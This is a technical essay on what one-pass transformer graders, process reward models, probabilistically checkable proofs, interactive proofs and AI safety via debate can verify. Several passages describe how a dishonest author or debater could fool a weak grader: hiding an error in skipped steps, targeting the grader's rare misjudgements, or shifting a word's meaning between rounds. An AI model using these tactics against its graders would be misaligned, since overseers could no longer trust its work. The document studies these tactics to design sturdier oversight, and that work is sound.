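Without the query, the tokens in one table could look up their entries in the tables before it, and the network could combine the tables in pairs. The query prevents this because it comes after the tables, so their tokens cannot attend to it.

The theorem concerns a decoder with L layers, H attention heads per layer, vectors of d numbers per head and p bits per number. If H × d × p is at most n^(2^(−4L)), the decoder cannot solve the task for L tables. It doesn't matter what function the feed-forward parts compute. The proof has four main steps:

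1. Divide the input into blocks, one for each table, one for the starting value and one for the query. In each layer, attention gives a token only a weighted sum and a total weight from each earlier block, for each head. This is at most 2Hdp bits.
2. The starting value and the query occupy one token each, so they receive few bits per layer. The tables receive nothing from them.
3. Show by induction that after ℓ layers, many different versions of tables ℓ to L still send exactly the same messages to all the later blocks.
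4. After L layers, many versions of the last table look identical to the final token. Two of them differ in an entry that the query can select. The network gives the same answer for both, so at least one answer is wrong.

Chen and colleagues show that a decoder with one more layer, L + 1 in total, can solve the task with a number of parameters that grows only as a power of log n. An encoder, in which tokens attend in both directions, needs only about log L layers, because its tables can depend on the query.

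The theorem shows that a decoder needs enough layers or enough width, but not that the task is outside TC0, so it cannot replace the assumption that TC0 ≠ NC1. *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) describes the task as a repeated version of the index function, which returns the entry at a given place in a list. Looking up an entry is in AC0, which is contained in TC0, and so is any fixed number of look-ups in a row. The theorem also does not apply to the cups, because each swap is a tiny table and a single layer can combine several of them.

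The theorem applies only at sizes far from practical ones. Suppose each layer's heads produce 4,096 numbers in total, with 16 bits each, so that H × d × p is 65,536. The bound then applies only to inputs of at least 2^256 tokens for one layer, and 2^4096 for two. The theorem is also about finding the final value, not judging a claim about it. A grader could be used to find the value by running it on all possible values in parallel, but this would multiply the width by the number of values, which is more than the bound allows.

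Even a bound of this kind seems very hard to prove for encoders. Chen and colleagues show that proving one would imply a breakthrough for threshold circuits. The argument that a grader reading the submission in both directions cannot make a given check therefore still depends on assumptions about circuit classes.

Three papers from 2026 extend the decoder result to other architectures. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) studies networks that mix full attention with linear attention, a variant that takes less compute. Even 2^(3L²) linear layers after each full-attention layer don't make up for too few full-attention layers. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026) proves a much stronger bound for state-space models. If a model with L layers composes L + 3 functions on N values with an error probability of at most 1/3, then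 d²p must be at least proportional to N/L³, where d is the size of the state. *Indexing* (2026) proves bounds for state-space models and recurrent networks that hold even with unlimited precision. Whether such bounds hold for ordinary transformers with several layers and unlimited precision is still an open question.

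## Asking for work that can be checked step by step

A grader that cannot work out the final order of the cups may still be able to check someone else's working. Suppose the author must write down the order after every swap, and not only at the end. For the example list, the working is:

1–2: BACDE; 2–5: BECDA; 1–3: CEBDA

To check one entry, the grader needs only the previous order, the swap and the new order. These take 7 + 4 + 7 = 18 bits, so a lookup table of depth 3 can do the check. For 128 swaps, 128 copies of the table run side by side, and one AND gate accepts if every copy accepts. This circuit has depth 4, and the depth would be the same for a million swaps.

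If every check passes, the claim is true. The cups start as ABCDE, so the first check guarantees that the first intermediate order is correct. Given that order, the second check guarantees the second, and so on up to the claim. A false claim therefore has no certificate that passes every check. The certificate's 127 intermediate orders add 889 bits to the 519 bits of the list and the claim.

Even a transformer with unique hard attention can do this. Suppose each swap and each order is one token, and they alternate. In B-RASP, the position of each order can attend to the nearest preceding swap and the nearest earlier order, and test whether the swap turns the earlier order into the current one. The last position then checks whether any order failed the test. This takes two layers of attention and no counting. No B-RASP program can check the final order without the intermediate orders.

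If the author copies the swaps into the working, the grader must also compare each copied swap with the original, because a careless or dishonest author could change a swap and then track the cups correctly. Line numbers on both lists make this comparison easier. Alternatively, the software that assembles the prompt can insert the author's cup orders into the original list, so that the author never copies a swap.

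### The Cook–Levin table

The same method works for any computation. A Turing machine, the standard model of a computer in complexity theory, has a tape divided into cells, a head positioned at one cell, and a fixed set of internal states. In each step, the machine reads the symbol under the head, then follows fixed rules to write a symbol, change its state and move the head by at most one cell.

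We can write a run of the machine as a table. Row t contains the whole tape after t steps, and the cell under the head also contains the internal state. Textbook proofs of the Cook–Levin theorem use this table to show that every NP problem can be translated into asking whether a formula is satisfiable.

Because the head moves at most one cell per step, each cell depends only on the cell directly above it and that cell's left and right neighbours. These four cells form a window. There are finitely many symbols and states, so a table of fixed size can check any window, however long the run is.

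Now take any NP problem, with its polynomial-time verifier V. The original certificate c may require a long sequential check, so we ask the author for c together with the full table of V's run on the claim x and c. A circuit checks this longer certificate as follows:

1. It compares the first row with x, c and the machine's starting state.
2. It checks every window, all at the same time.
3. It uses an OR gate to test whether some cell in the last row contains the accepting state.
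4. It joins all the results with one AND gate.

If V takes p(n) steps, the table has about p(n)² cells, which is polynomial in n. The circuit has constant depth and no majority gates, so every NP problem has certificates that an AC0 circuit can check. Beyersdorff, Datta and colleagues (2013) sketch this argument in *Verifying Proofs in Constant Depth* and call the result folklore. Krebs, Limaye and colleagues (2013) point out in *Small Depth Proof Systems* that limiting verifiers to AC0 does not shrink NP, even though AC0 circuits can't compute parity.

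The author does the sequential work and the grader checks it in parallel. For problems in P, such as the cups, the author doesn't have to guess anything, and the certificate just records what a program would have computed. But its length can be a serious problem. If V takes n² steps, the table has about n⁴ cells, or 100 million for a claim of 100 symbols.

### Comparing certificate designs

For a run of 1,000 steps on 1,000 cells, the full table has a million cells, not counting the starting row, and needs a million window checks. At one token per cell, the table is about four times as long as a context window of 256,000 tokens.

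Most of this table is repetition, because each step changes at most one symbol. A log of changes records, for each step, the head's position, the symbol it read, the symbol it wrote and the new state. For a machine with 8 symbols and 32 states, the log takes 21 bits per step, or 21,000 bits, while the full table takes about 9 million.

With the log, the grader can still check the machine's rules by comparing neighbouring entries, but it must also check that each symbol the head read is the one most recently written to that cell, possibly hundreds of steps earlier. An AC0 circuit can do this by comparing the cell numbers of all 499,500 pairs of entries. In a transformer, each entry has to attend to the latest earlier entry with the same cell number.

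The author can make this search unnecessary by adding a second copy of the log, sorted by cell and then by time. Entries about the same cell are then next to each other, so the grader can compare each symbol read with the last symbol written by looking at neighbouring entries. The grader must also use the step number of each entry in the sorted copy to check it against the original log. If every entry matches, the sorted copy has 1,000 entries, and each entry comes strictly after the previous one in the sort order, then no step is missing or repeated.

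For the cups, a log would name only the two cups exchanged in each swap: A and B, then A and E, then B and C. This saves little with five cups, but for 1,000 swaps among 1,000 cups, the log contains 2,000 cup names, while the full table contains a million.

For a nested rule or formula, the natural certificate lists the value of every gate. A rule that combines 1,000 conditions with two-input ANDs and ORs has 999 gates, so 999 bits are enough however deep the nesting. The grader checks each gate against its two inputs. The preprint of *Verifying Proofs in Constant Depth* (Beyersdorff, Datta and colleagues, 2012) uses the same method for a P-complete circuit problem, with a value for every wire. Whoever writes the certificate should number the gates and write lines such as "gate 17 = gate 4 AND gate 9 = false", because otherwise the grader has to match brackets to find each gate's inputs.

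A path between two points in a network certifies that they are connected. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, prove that checking a proposed path is in TC0, since a circuit can look up all its links at once and combine the results with an AND. This holds whether the list of links is in the prompt or the neural network memorised it during training. When the list is in the prompt, the check doesn't need majority gates, so it is also in AC0. Finding a path of one-way links, however, is complete for NL, the version of the class L in which the program may guess, and NL is probably not contained in TC0.

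The opposite claim, that no path exists, also has a short certificate. Krebs and colleagues use a cut, in which the author marks every point that the starting point can reach. The grader checks that the starting point has a mark, that the target has none, and that no link leads from a marked point to an unmarked one. To show that nobody on the internet can reach a server in a network of 1,000 machines, the author needs 1,000 marks.

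Feng and colleagues model reasoning as a path from premises to a conclusion, but a conclusion often needs several premises at once. For such a conclusion, the certificate is a numbered list in which each line names a rule and the lines it uses. The grader must also check that every line uses only earlier lines. Without this check, an author could justify line 8 by line 9 and line 9 by line 8, and each step would look valid by itself.

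| Certificate | Size for 1,000 steps on 1,000 cells | What the grader does | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full table of states | 1,000,000 cells | Compares each cell with three cells in the row above | Small states, such as five cups |
| Log of changes | 1,000 entries | Compares neighbours and searches for the last entry about the same cell | Large states that change little |
| Log with a sorted copy | 2,000 entries | Compares neighbours and looks up entries by number | The same, for a grader that is bad at searching |
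| Value of every gate | Several million bits | Compares each gate with its inputs | Nested rules and formulas |
| Path in a graph | 1,000 links between states of 1,000 cells each | Finds each link in a list or tests it against a rule | Networks and chains of references |

The last two designs are poor choices for this run. Translating the run into a circuit takes several gates per cell. Writing it as a path means writing the full table, because the path goes from one complete state of the machine to the next.

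A grader that compares neighbouring lines reliably but often misses the latest entry about a cell may do better with a certificate longer than the shortest one, if it fits in the context window. But a longer certificate requires more checks, so a small error rate per check matters more.

### Checks that read only a few bits

In all these designs, most of the checks are small, and only the final AND gate depends on the whole certificate. NC0, the class of constant-depth circuits whose gates have at most two inputs, does not allow such a gate. Each output of an NC0 circuit depends on a constant number of input bits, so the circuit's verdict cannot depend on a whole submission.

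Beyersdorff and colleagues therefore use a definition in which the circuit outputs theorems instead of accepting proofs. For each length n, a circuit Cₙ takes a proof and outputs a claim of n bits. The circuits form a proof system for a set of claims if two conditions hold:

- for every string p of the right length, Cₙ(p) is a true claim;
- for every true claim y of length n, some p gives Cₙ(p) = y.

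Such a circuit never rejects anything. Given a garbled proof, it outputs some other true claim. Grading with it would require comparing its output with the author's claim bit by bit, which again needs the large AND gate.

A version of the cups problem has an NC0 proof system. A claim is a list of n arbitrary rearrangements that returns the cups to ABCDE, and a proof is any sequence of n − 1 orders of the cups. The circuit adds ABCDE at both ends of the sequence and outputs the rearrangement that turns each order into the next. This list always returns the cups to ABCDE, and every list that does so has a proof. Each rearrangement in the output depends on only two neighbouring orders, although deciding whether a given list returns the cups to ABCDE is NC1-complete.

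The NP-complete problem 3-SAT also has an NC0 proof system if the encoding reserves one bit for every possible condition on three variables. For 100 variables, that is 1,293,600 bits. In the system Beyersdorff and colleagues describe in the 2012 preprint, the proof consists of an assignment and a suggested list of conditions, and the circuit deletes every condition that the assignment violates. Each output bit depends on four proof bits, one from the suggested list and three from the assignment. Across all possible proofs, the circuit outputs exactly the satisfiable lists.

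By contrast, the strings with exactly one 1 have no NC0 proof system, even though an AC0 circuit can recognise them by testing that some bit is 1 and that no two bits are. Suppose each output bit depends on at most k proof bits. For each position i, some setting of at most k proof bits makes output i equal to 1. A random proof contains that setting with probability at least 1/2^k, so output i is 1 with at least that probability. Two outputs can never be 1 at the same time, so the n probabilities add up to at most 1, which gives n ≤ 2^k. For strings of 1,000 bits, some output must depend on at least ten proof bits, and this minimum grows with log n.

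With two inputs per gate, the circuit therefore needs depth at least about log log n. Krebs and colleagues show that a constant multiple of this depth is enough for every regular language, meaning every property that a machine with a fixed number of states can check in one reading. In their system, a proof divides the string into halves, quarters and so on, and gives the machine's state at both ends of each piece. Where the states don't fit together, the circuit replaces the piece with a stored string that fits.

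Whether a set of claims has an NC0 proof system thus depends little on how hard the claims are to decide. Parity has one even though it is outside AC0, but majority does not. Some NP problems need the full power of AC0. Krebs and colleagues report a proof of this by Srikanth Srinivasan that uses an error-correcting code, in which any two valid strings differ in a large fraction of their positions. Any proof bit that affects the output must therefore influence a large fraction of the output bits.

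The practical use of these results is in designing certificates. The 3-SAT system works because every condition has a reserved place, so the circuit's wiring already connects it to the right three variables. If the conditions came in arbitrary order, the circuit would first have to look up which variables each one involves. A fixed layout can likewise save a neural grader some searching. The results don't mean, however, that a grader could judge a submission by reading a few bits of it.

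### Which solutions a process reward model can grade

A process reward model is a grader that scores each step of a solution, not only the final answer. If it scores the whole solution in one forward pass, it has the same limits as other one-pass graders. He et al. conclude that such a grader can check a solution only if a constant-depth circuit can derive each step from the input and a bounded number of earlier steps. A solution that lists the order of the cups after every swap meets this condition, since each order follows from the previous order and one swap.

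The limit on the number of earlier steps is stricter than necessary. A TC0 circuit can add any number of earlier lines, so a grader could also check a step such as "the 1,000 amounts above total 48,210". The rest of the condition does not apply when the conclusion can be checked on its own, as two factors of a given number can. The grader can then ignore any gaps in the explanation of how the author found the factors.

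The condition matters most when a solution leaves something out. Suppose an author writes the order after each of the first 32 swaps and then only the order after swap 128. The last step covers 96 swaps, so checking it is itself a cups problem. He and colleagues say that to grade a step that omits sequential work, a shallow process reward model must redo that work, which a single pass cannot do if the gap grows with the list. A one-pass grader can do little more than test the parity of such a step. A dishonest author can make all the visible steps correct and put the error in the gap.

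A grader can still detect that a step is missing. In the cups example, it only has to check that the solution states an order after every swap. So it is better to specify in advance what each step must contain, and reject any solution that omits one, than to let the grader judge whether a jump looks plausible.

The size of the gap a network can bridge depends on its depth. He and colleagues trained small transformers to give the running product of a list of even rearrangements of five objects, without written working. During training, the networks received the correct product at every position. Networks with two layers were accurate for about the first 8 rearrangements, those with four layers for about 30, and those with eight for about 110.

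Another of their experiments suggests that planning for gaps of this size is unwise. They trained four-layer networks on lists of 16 to 128 rearrangements to write down only every k-th product. Networks that wrote every product solved the task perfectly, but even those that skipped every other product did no better than guessing. Four layers can easily combine two rearrangements at a time, so training must have failed to find the method. This is only indirect evidence about graders, because the networks had to write the products, not grade someone else's. But I have found no reason in the theory to expect grading to be easier to learn across gaps.

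Feng and colleagues are more optimistic, and infer from their result about paths that shallow transformers can easily tell whether a response is correct. The theorem supports this only for responses that include every step of the argument. If a response contains only the conclusion, the grader has to find the path itself, which Feng and colleagues show is hard.

The rule for combining the step scores also matters. The circuit for the cups uses an AND, so one wrong step out of 128 leads to rejection. If a developer averages the scores instead, one wrong step lowers the result by less than 1%. Taking the lowest score is closer to the AND.

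A high score may depend only on the stated answer, so it does not prove that the grader followed the steps. In a similar case, He and colleagues made reasoning models answer mathematics problems from an altered version of the models' own working. Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 percentage points, apparently because the models could still find the sentence that contained the answer. This shortcut may be harmless in a model that answers questions, but it is a fault in a grader of step-by-step work. A simple test for it is to shuffle the steps of a correct solution in which the order matters. If the grader's scores hardly change, it is probably not checking the steps.

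### Claims without a known short certificate

A limit on depth alone never rules out a certificate. Beyersdorff and colleagues note that every set of claims a program can decide has a constant-depth proof system if the circuits may be arbitrarily large. However, for some claims, such as the claim that no assignment satisfies a 3-SAT list, nobody knows a certificate that is always short enough to submit.

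A proof of such a claim could list every assignment, one per line, and name a condition that each one violates. A constant-depth circuit could easily check these lines, but n variables require 2ⁿ of them. Even at one token per line, a context window of 256,000 tokens could fit the list for at most 17 variables.

Proof systems such as resolution do much better on many lists. A resolution step takes two conditions, one containing a variable and the other its negation, drops that variable from both, and joins what remains into a new condition. For example, "A or B" and "not B or C" give "A or C". If the author derives an empty condition, the list cannot be satisfied. The grader can check each step against two earlier lines. However, for some lists every resolution proof is exponentially long.

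Some other system always has short proofs exactly when NP equals coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. Krebs and colleagues believe the two classes differ, but proving this seems very difficult, since nobody has even ruled out NC0 proof systems for tautologies.

Many ordinary claims have this form:

- No combination of settings makes this program crash.
- These two chip designs always give the same output.
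- No delivery plan is cheaper than this one.

In each case, an author who has one counterexample can submit it as a certificate that the claim is false, but supporting the claim requires ruling out every possible counterexample.

Some claims of this kind do have short certificates because the problem has extra structure. The cut for unreachable servers is one example. Another is the claim that a list of conditions is unsatisfiable, when each condition mentions only two variables. Each condition "A or B" gives two one-way links: if A is false, B must be true, and if B is false, A must be true. The list is unsatisfiable exactly when, for some variable, one chain of links leads from "true" to "false" and another leads back, so the author can submit those two chains as the certificate.

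The question about mixing ingredients to meet nutrient targets also has certificates for both answers. If a suitable mix exists, the author submits it. If none exists, the author can submit a multiplier for each equation such that the multiplied equations add up to an impossible one, in which a sum of non-negative amounts equals a negative number. The grader only has to multiply and add, which TC0 circuits can do.

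When no such structure is available, the author can still make a narrower claim. For example, there may be no certificate for "this program never crashes" that fits in the context window, but the author can claim that the program does not crash on 200 specific inputs and supply a log for each. A grader can check those logs step by step, but should then accept only the claim about those inputs.

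## Checking by random samples and by questioning the author

A single forward pass can check all 128 steps of a cups certificate if the certificate fits in the context window. Sampling is useful when the certificate doesn't fit, or when each step needs a separate model call or a minute of an expert's time. But random checks are poor at finding rare errors. If one of the 128 steps is wrong, a random sample of ten steps includes it with probability 10/128, or 7.8%. To find it with 95% probability, the grader would have to check 122 steps.

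Sampling is more likely to find a wrong step when more steps are wrong. Ten random samples from the 128 steps include a wrong one 67% of the time if 13 are wrong, and over 99.9% of the time if half are. But a dishonest author needs only one wrong step to reach a false order.

### Spreading one error over the whole certificate

A probabilistically checkable proof (PCP) is a certificate written in a format where any attempted proof of a false claim contains many detectable errors. *Composition of low-error 2-query PCPs using decodable PCPs* (Dinur and Harsha, 2009) defines a verifier that reads the claim, tosses coins to choose a few places in the proof, and accepts or rejects based on the symbols there. Every true claim has a proof that the verifier always accepts. If the claim is false, the verifier accepts any string offered as a proof with probability at most δ, a constant below 1. The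 PCP theorem states that every NP problem has proofs of this kind for which the verifier tosses O(log n) coins and reads a constant number of bits.

Dinur and Harsha note that all known constructions encode an ordinary certificate. Many of the encodings use polynomials, because two different polynomials of degree at most k have equal values at no more than k points. A simplified version for 128 swaps, with all arithmetic modulo the prime 65,537, works as follows:

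1. Number the 120 orders and the ten swaps. The author finds the polynomial P of degree at most 128 for which P(0), …, P(128) are the successive orders, and writes down its values at all 65,537 points.
2. The grader knows the list, so it can use a polynomial S for which S(t) is the swap at step t. A fixed polynomial N(s, p) gives the order that results when swap s acts on order p. Every step is right exactly when E(t) = P(t) − N(S(t), P(t−1)) is zero for t = 1, …, 128.
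3. A polynomial is zero at those points exactly when it is a multiple of Z(t) = (t−1)(t−2)…(t−128). The author therefore also writes down all the values of the quotient Q = E/Z.
4. The grader picks a random t, reads P(t−1), P(t) and Q(t), and tests whether E(t) = Z(t) × Q(t). It also compares P(0) with ABCDE and P(128) with the claimed order.

E has degree at most 16,375. If even one step is wrong, E and Z × Q are different polynomials, so they agree on at most a quarter of the points. Checking one random point then catches the error with probability at least 75%, and checking four misses it at most 0.4% of the time.

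The two tables contain about 2.2 million bits, while the plain certificate has 889. The calculation also assumes that the tables contain values of polynomials with the promised degrees. A dishonest author could write anything, so a complete PCP must also test this. The survey *Short Locally Testable Codes and Proofs* covers codes for which reading very few bits is enough for an approximate test of this kind.

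For long claims, better encodings make proofs much shorter. In *3-Query RLDCs are Strictly Stronger than 3-Query LDCs*, Gur, Minzer and colleagues (2025) construct PCPs of proximity, which are proofs that test whether an input is close to one with the required property. They need only three reads and have quasi-linear length, meaning n times a power of log n. Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and colleagues (2016) achieve linear length and a constant number of reads for circuit satisfiability, if the verifier and the author interact over three rounds.

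The author must also finish the proof before learning which places the grader will read. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017, the full version of a 2008 paper) points out that the verifier must either hold the whole proof or have a guarantee that the prover can't change it later. If the grader merely asked the author for P(t−1), P(t) and Q(t), an author who knew t could invent three numbers that fit.

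A PCP reduces how much of the certificate the grader reads, but not the depth the grader needs, because a constant-depth circuit can already check every step of an ordinary certificate. The grader still has to evaluate S(t), which depends on the whole list of swaps.

### Handing the verifier's own work to the author

In an interactive proof, the verifier asks questions that depend on random choices, and the author, called the prover, answers them. An honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim, but no prover, however powerful, can convince it of a false one with probability above some limit, such as 1/2.

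The verifier can even use the prover to do a computation that it could not do itself. Suppose an author claims a final order for n swaps and gives no working. A constant-depth verifier can check the claim with the disguise from the proof that random lists are hard:

1. Disguise the list of swaps by mixing random rearrangements into its entries, and keep the first and last of these to recover the original final order later.
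2. Make a decoy by disguising a list of n entries that move no cups, using new random rearrangements. Everything between the first and the last of these cancels, so the verifier knows the decoy's result.
3. Send both lists in random order and ask the author for their results.
4. Reject if the answer for the decoy is wrong, or if the other answer, after removal of the disguise, contradicts the claim.

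Both lists are uniformly random, so the author cannot tell them apart. To defend a false claim, the author must answer wrongly on the real list and correctly on the decoy, which succeeds with probability at most 1/2. With ten separate pairs, this probability falls below 0.1%. Each entry depends on at most three rearrangements, so the verifier can prepare the lists and check the replies in constant depth.

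This does not contradict the limits on one-pass graders, because the author does the tracking. The method also needs two passes, one to prepare the question and one to judge the reply, and the random choices must stay secret. In practice, software that could disguise the list could track the cups just as easily.

Goldwasser, Gutfreund and colleagues (2007), in *Verifying and decoding in constant depth*, proved that any interactive proof with k rounds can be converted into one with k + O(1) rounds whose verifier is in NC0 in every round. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum report that such verifiers can still check all of PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE contains NP and is probably much larger. Rothblum's 2009 thesis, *Delegating computation reliably*, presents the conversion as a general way to make the verifier's parallel running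 time constant. Gutfreund, Healy and colleagues (2007), in *A (De)constructive Approach to Program Checking*, applied delegation to the related problem of checking unreliable programs.

With the tools from earlier sections, one can build such a conversion in four steps:

1. Replace the verifier's questions with plain random bits. A theorem of Goldwasser and Sipser from the 1980s allows this at the cost of about two extra rounds. The verifier then has nothing to compute until the conversation ends.
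2. Ask the author for the Cook–Levin table of the computation that turns the finished conversation into a verdict.
3. Check every window of this table at the same time.
4. Combine the results. This needs an AND gate with many inputs, which NC0 does not allow. Barrington's construction turns the AND into a list of rearrangements in which each entry depends on one window. The verifier disguises this list and asks the author for its result, as in the cups protocol.

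Repeating the last step a fixed number of times makes its risk of error as small as desired, but the risk cannot shrink as n grows, because an NC0 verdict depends on a constant number of bits. A neural grader could stop after the third step, since one attention layer can compute a large AND. Ordinary software could generate the random questions, and the grader would run only once, on the complete record.

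### Proofs that a feasible author can produce

The conversion does not make the honest author's task easier. For the hardest problems in PSPACE, answering the verifier's questions probably takes more than polynomial time. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum therefore designed interactive proofs that let a much weaker verifier check computations an author can carry out in polynomial time.

Their theorem covers circuits of size S and depth d that a program with O(log S) bits of memory can generate. The prover runs in time polynomial in S, and the verifier runs in time n times a polynomial in d and log S. The messages total d × polylog(S) bits. For circuits whose depth is a power of log n, the verifier therefore takes slightly more than linear time.

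Jin (2024), in *Doubly Efficient Proof Systems*, explains the protocol by first describing one that fails. The verifier asks for the two inputs of the output gate, picks one at random, asks for the inputs of the gate that produced it, and continues down to the input of the circuit. This is fast, but it finds a single lie near the bottom with probability of only about 1/2^d, where d is the number of levels. For 128 swaps combined in pairs, there are seven levels, so the probability is about 1/128, the same as from checking one swap at random.

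As in a PCP, the remedy is to encode the values so that a false layer differs from the true one almost everywhere. Each layer becomes a polynomial in several variables, and the verifier moves down one layer at a time:

1. The value of one layer's polynomial at any point is a sum over pairs of gates in the layer below. The sum has too many terms for the verifier to add.
2. A sum-check protocol replaces the claim about this sum with a claim about two random points of the lower layer's polynomial.
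3. The prover sends the values of that polynomial along the line through the two points, in the form of a polynomial in one variable. The verifier picks a random point on the line, which leaves one claim to check.
4. After d layers, the remaining claim concerns the polynomial for the input. The verifier computes that value itself.

A small example shows how sum-check works. Let f(x, y) = 3x + 2y + xy. Its four values for x and y equal to 0 or 1 add up to 11, but a dishonest prover claims 12. The verifier asks for the polynomial g(x) = f(x, 0) + f(x, 1). The true answer, 7x + 2, gives g(0) + g(1) = 11, so the prover has to send a different polynomial, such as 8x + 2. Working modulo 101, the verifier picks a random r from 0 to 100 and asks for a proof that f(r, 0) + f(r, 1) = 8r + 2. This is true only if r = 0, so with probability 100/101 the prover has to defend another false claim, now about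 a sum with half as many terms. When no variables remain, the verifier can check the claim directly.

All of this takes O(d log n) rounds, according to Goldreich and Rothblum, in *Constant-round interactive proof systems for AC0[2] and NC1*. For NC1 circuits with a sufficiently regular structure, they reduce this to O(1/δ²) rounds for any constant δ > 0, with about n^δ bits of communication.

| Interactive proof | Claims it covers | Honest author's work | Verifier's work | Rounds |
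|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser, Gutfreund and colleagues | All of PSPACE | May be infeasible | Polynomial in total, constant depth per round | A constant number more than the original proof |
| Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum | Circuits of depth d | Polynomial in the circuit's size | Close to linear in n if d is small | O(d log n) |
| Goldreich and Rothblum | Regular NC1 circuits | Polynomial | n^(1 + o(1)) | Constant |

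The 2008 protocol suits devices with little total computing power, such as the phones and sensors that Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum mention. The 2007 result fits a transformer better, because a transformer can do a lot of work in parallel but few steps in sequence. For problems in P, though, a neural grader needs neither, because a feasible author can write out the whole Cook–Levin table without any conversation. Interaction helps with these problems mainly when the table is too long to submit.

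### Two authors who disagree

Suppose two authors claim different final orders for the same 128 swaps, and one of them is honest. The grader asks both for the order after swap 64. If their answers differ, it continues with the first half, and otherwise with the second. After seven questions, the two authors agree on the order before some swap and disagree on the order after it. The grader checks that one swap to find out which author is wrong. A million swaps take 20 questions. One author alone could not provide this guarantee, because the grader would have no second answer to show which half contains the error.

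Competition can also settle claims for which no short certificate is known. One example is the claim that there is a value of x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃, and so on, with all the conditions in a 3-SAT list met. Deciding whether such claims are true is PSPACE-complete. In a debate, the proponent of the claim chooses the "there is" variables and the opponent chooses the "for every" variables, in turn. The judge then checks whether the chosen values meet all the conditions, which takes constant depth. Whichever side is right has a strategy that wins whatever the other side does.

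In this version, the judge reads every move. Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor (1995) proved in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* that a judge can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE using O(log n) random bits and reading only a constant number of bits from the debate. With a single author, a judge under the same limits can decide only the problems in NP, by the PCP theorem.

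Having the proponent add a PCP of the finished debate would not be enough, because the proponent could misquote one of the opponent's moves and a judge who reads a few bits would probably miss the change. The opponent also gains nothing by encoding its moves in a form that is easy to check. A proof for debates therefore has to handle two writers with opposite interests.

### From formal debates to arguments in prose

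Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI Safety via Debate*, proposed using this kind of contest to supervise AI systems. Two models argue for different answers in short statements, and a person decides which one gave the more truthful and useful information. In a small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. When two debaters chose the pixels, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. These debaters could not lie about a pixel's value, whereas a debater who writes prose can make false statements.

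The PSPACE result for debate assumes optimal play, which may require exponentially many steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols in which the honest side needs only polynomially many steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. The judge consults human judgement a constant number of times. These protocols assume that the debaters can write the task as a step-by-step computation that sometimes needs a person to answer a question.

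A dishonest debater may split a false claim into many smaller ones, at least one of which is false but infeasible to find. The honest side can then know that the conclusion is wrong without being able to point to an error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, addresses this problem. One model, the prover, splits the claim, and the other, the estimator, gives each part a probability without having to locate the false one. The prover then picks a part and argues that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that part.

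The guarantee requires stability, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the parts must change the probability of the conclusion only a little. The cups certificate fails this condition. If each of its 128 steps independently has a 99% chance of being right, the whole chain has only a 28% chance of being right. Many mathematical proofs have the same weakness, while a conclusion that rests on several separate lines of evidence is more likely to be stable.

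Prose meets even fewer of the conditions behind PCPs. One wrong order of the cups changes most of the entries in a table of polynomial values, but one wrong sentence in an essay leaves the other sentences unchanged. An author could write a formal proof and encode it, but an ordinary program could then check the proof directly. Without an encoding, a judge who reads only part of an argument depends on the opponent to find the flaw, and two copies of the same model may well overlook the same flaw.

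Debate also makes the judge's rare mistakes more important. Suppose a grader misjudges 1% of single steps, all of the same type. Random sampling seldom picks those steps, but a dishonest debater who knows the weakness can make the false step one of that type, and the dispute will end there. The grader's average accuracy on single steps is therefore a poor predictor of how it will do in a debate. It is better to test the grader on steps that a model has chosen in order to win.

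Words can also change meaning between rounds. A debater might use "safe" to mean "passed its tests" in one statement and "cannot cause harm" in the next. Numbering the claims, forbidding later edits and making debaters quote the exact line they dispute would bring prose somewhat closer to the formal model. If the judge samples lines at random, software should draw the sample only after both sides have submitted their final text.

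## Letting the grader reason before its verdict

If a grader may write before it decides, it can produce the intermediate orders of the cups itself. It reads each order back with the next swap, then compares the last order with the claim.

Each written token carries the result of one forward pass into the next, where all L layers are available again. A chain of 3,000 tokens therefore allows about 3,000 × L layers in sequence. Li and colleagues use this to evaluate a circuit of any depth, with one token per gate:

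1. Number the gates so that every gate comes after its inputs.
2. Store the type of the next gate, and the numbers of its two inputs, in each position encoding.
3. At each position, fetch the two input values with attention and compute the gate in the feed-forward part.
4. Write the result as the next token.

Constant precision and vectors of about log n entries are enough for this. A circuit that updates the row of cups one swap at a time has a number of gates proportional to n, so a chain of that length can track the cups.

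Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to combine rearrangements of five objects. Without a chain, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, no better than guessing among five numbers. One set of networks received the intermediate results as training labels but could not write them down and read them back. These networks also failed, so the extra labels alone do not explain why the networks with a chain succeeded. On addition modulo 7, which is in TC0, the labels were enough without a chain for inputs of moderate length.

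### Power by chain length

| Tokens written for an input of length n | What the grader can decide |
|---|---|
| None | Problems in TC0 only |
| Proportional to log n | Still problems in TC0 only |
| Proportional to n | Everything a program can do in about n steps, and nothing that takes much more than n² |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly P |
| No limit | Everything a Turing machine can decide |

The table assumes log precision. The proofs for linear and polynomial chains use averaging hard attention, but Kolaitis and Sengupta report that softmax attention can also simulate any Turing machine if the chain has no length limit.

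A chain of about log n tokens adds no computational power because a circuit can try every possible chain at once. Suppose the tokens are single bits and the grader writes 20 of them for an input of length n = 1,000. There are about a million, or n², possible chains, and the circuit contains a copy of the network's computation for each one. Each copy checks, for all 20 positions in parallel, whether the network would write that token after the ones before it. Only one chain passes, and an OR gate outputs its verdict. A larger vocabulary raises the exponent in the circuit's size, but the size stays polynomial and the depth stays constant.

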